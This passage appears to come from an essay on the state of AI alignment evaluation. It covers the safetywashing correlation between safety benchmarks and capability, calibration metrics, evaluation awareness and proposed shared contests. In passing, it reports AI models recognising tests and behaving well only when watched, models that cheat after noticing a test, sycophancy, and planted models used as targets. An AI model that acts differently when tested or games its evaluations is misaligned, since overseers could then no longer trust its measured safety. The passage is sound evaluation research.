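Ren and colleagues tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on capability benchmarks, including mathematics, reasoning and medical questions, and put them on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in scores, and each model's value on it was its capabilities score. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed (a Spearman correlation).

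A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models did worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
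| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −0.67 |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, the benchmarks in the first four rows are in effect capability tests, and a developer could present a larger model's better scores on them as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. With 26 models, a correlation below about 0.4 in either direction could easily be due to chance, so the result for Discrim-Eval doesn't show that it is completely independent of capability.

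The choice of formula can create the overlap. Suppose one model states 90 per cent confidence in every answer and is right 90 per cent of the time, while another states 60 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly. Yet the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared errors of such probabilities, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second (lower is better), because it also rewards accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that only compares stated confidence with accuracy had a correlation of 0.20.

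The models in the study are now several generations old, and later evidence is piecemeal. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is less well aligned than more capable recent models in its Opus and Mythos classes, as we would expect if alignment scores rose with capability. But it also found Mythos 5 slightly less well aligned than the earlier Mythos Preview. Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, so the negative correlation found in 2024 doesn't always hold. These comparisons can't separate the effect of capability from that of better alignment training, since developers usually improve both between releases.

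A contest between alignment methods could avoid much of the problem by giving every team the same model, so that any difference in the final scores would come from what the teams did to it. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, which they consider misleading for comparing different models but potentially sound for comparing methods applied to the same model. Organisers would still have to check that a winning method had not simply made the model more capable.

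### Models that change between rounds

A protein measured in 1994 still has the same shape, so analysts can test a new program on an old target. Alignment tests examine the models themselves, which developers replace between rounds, and developers also replace the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores in earlier safety reports are generally not comparable with its own. Within three weeks of that report, OpenAI changed some of its alignment tests and published new results for Astra. Organisers could deal with this by keeping old models and running them on every new test, much as CASP's assessors used ColabFold as a baseline.

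A baseline would not help if the failures that matter appear only in systems more capable than any yet tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that risk keeps rising with capability until something goes badly wrong, and that the lack of a disaster so far is only weak evidence of safety. One reason to believe this is that a weaker model may behave well only because it can't recognise a test or misbehave without being caught. Ren and colleagues also mention the worry that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its alignment does.

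Statistics can't fill this gap. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate on tests of that kind is probably below about 0.3 per cent. But we can't infer from this the failure rate of a later model, or of the same model in situations the tests left out.

People who expect AI to develop gradually can reply, as Paul Christiano argued in the debate over AlphaFold 2, that a slightly worse system comes before each very capable one. If so, serious failures should be preceded by milder ones that researchers can study. Evaluation awareness partly fits this pattern, since it was visible in models' written reasoning long before it made Apollo doubt its results for Astra. The change from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 fits less well. Four days after peralice published a post about models that keep cheating after they notice a test, Fable 5.2 came out, and it mostly stopped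 cheating when told it was being tested.

Anthropic compares new models with earlier ones when it assesses risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties. This reasoning is reasonable for a model that resembles earlier ones, but the most capable model of its day has no equally capable predecessor. The company rated the risk from Opus 4.8 as very low but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that Anthropic's automated evaluators come largely from the same model family, so they may agree because they share blind spots.

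The claim about untested systems is hard to refute, because any test that finds no failures is compatible with it. It would be easier to test if its supporters said in advance which failures they expect at which level of capability. Organisers could record those forecasts, and those of people who expect no such failures, and score both when the next models arrive.

### Proposals for shared tests

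Several groups have set up contests or shared tools that address one or two of these obstacles:

- **SafeBench** offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, where many of the *Safetywashing* team worked, opened it in March 2024. *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement* says that entries had to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities", which deals with the overlap that Ren and colleagues measured. It was a contest to design tests, not to do well on them.
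- **The Alignment League Benchmark** gets round the lack of an agreed target by choosing a narrow one, cooperation. As Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* explains, AI agents play games in randomly assigned teams, and the score shows which agents make their teams do better. An agent could raise its team's score just by being a stronger player, so the benchmark may have the overlap with capability that SafeBench tried to exclude.
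- **The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge** hides its answers, as CASP does. According to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026), participants submitted programs that predict how models will respond to unseen benchmark questions from a small number of known responses. It tests methods of evaluation, not alignment. The same format could be used for forecasts about models that don't exist yet.
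- **EvalDetectBench** is an open tool for measuring how easily models recognise a given test. An organiser could run it before each round and drop the tests that are easiest to spot.

The published sets of planted models could supply targets with known answers, and Wang's team proposes checks that would reject badly damaged models. New sets for each round should use several training methods, so that no tool could win by detecting the traces of a single method.
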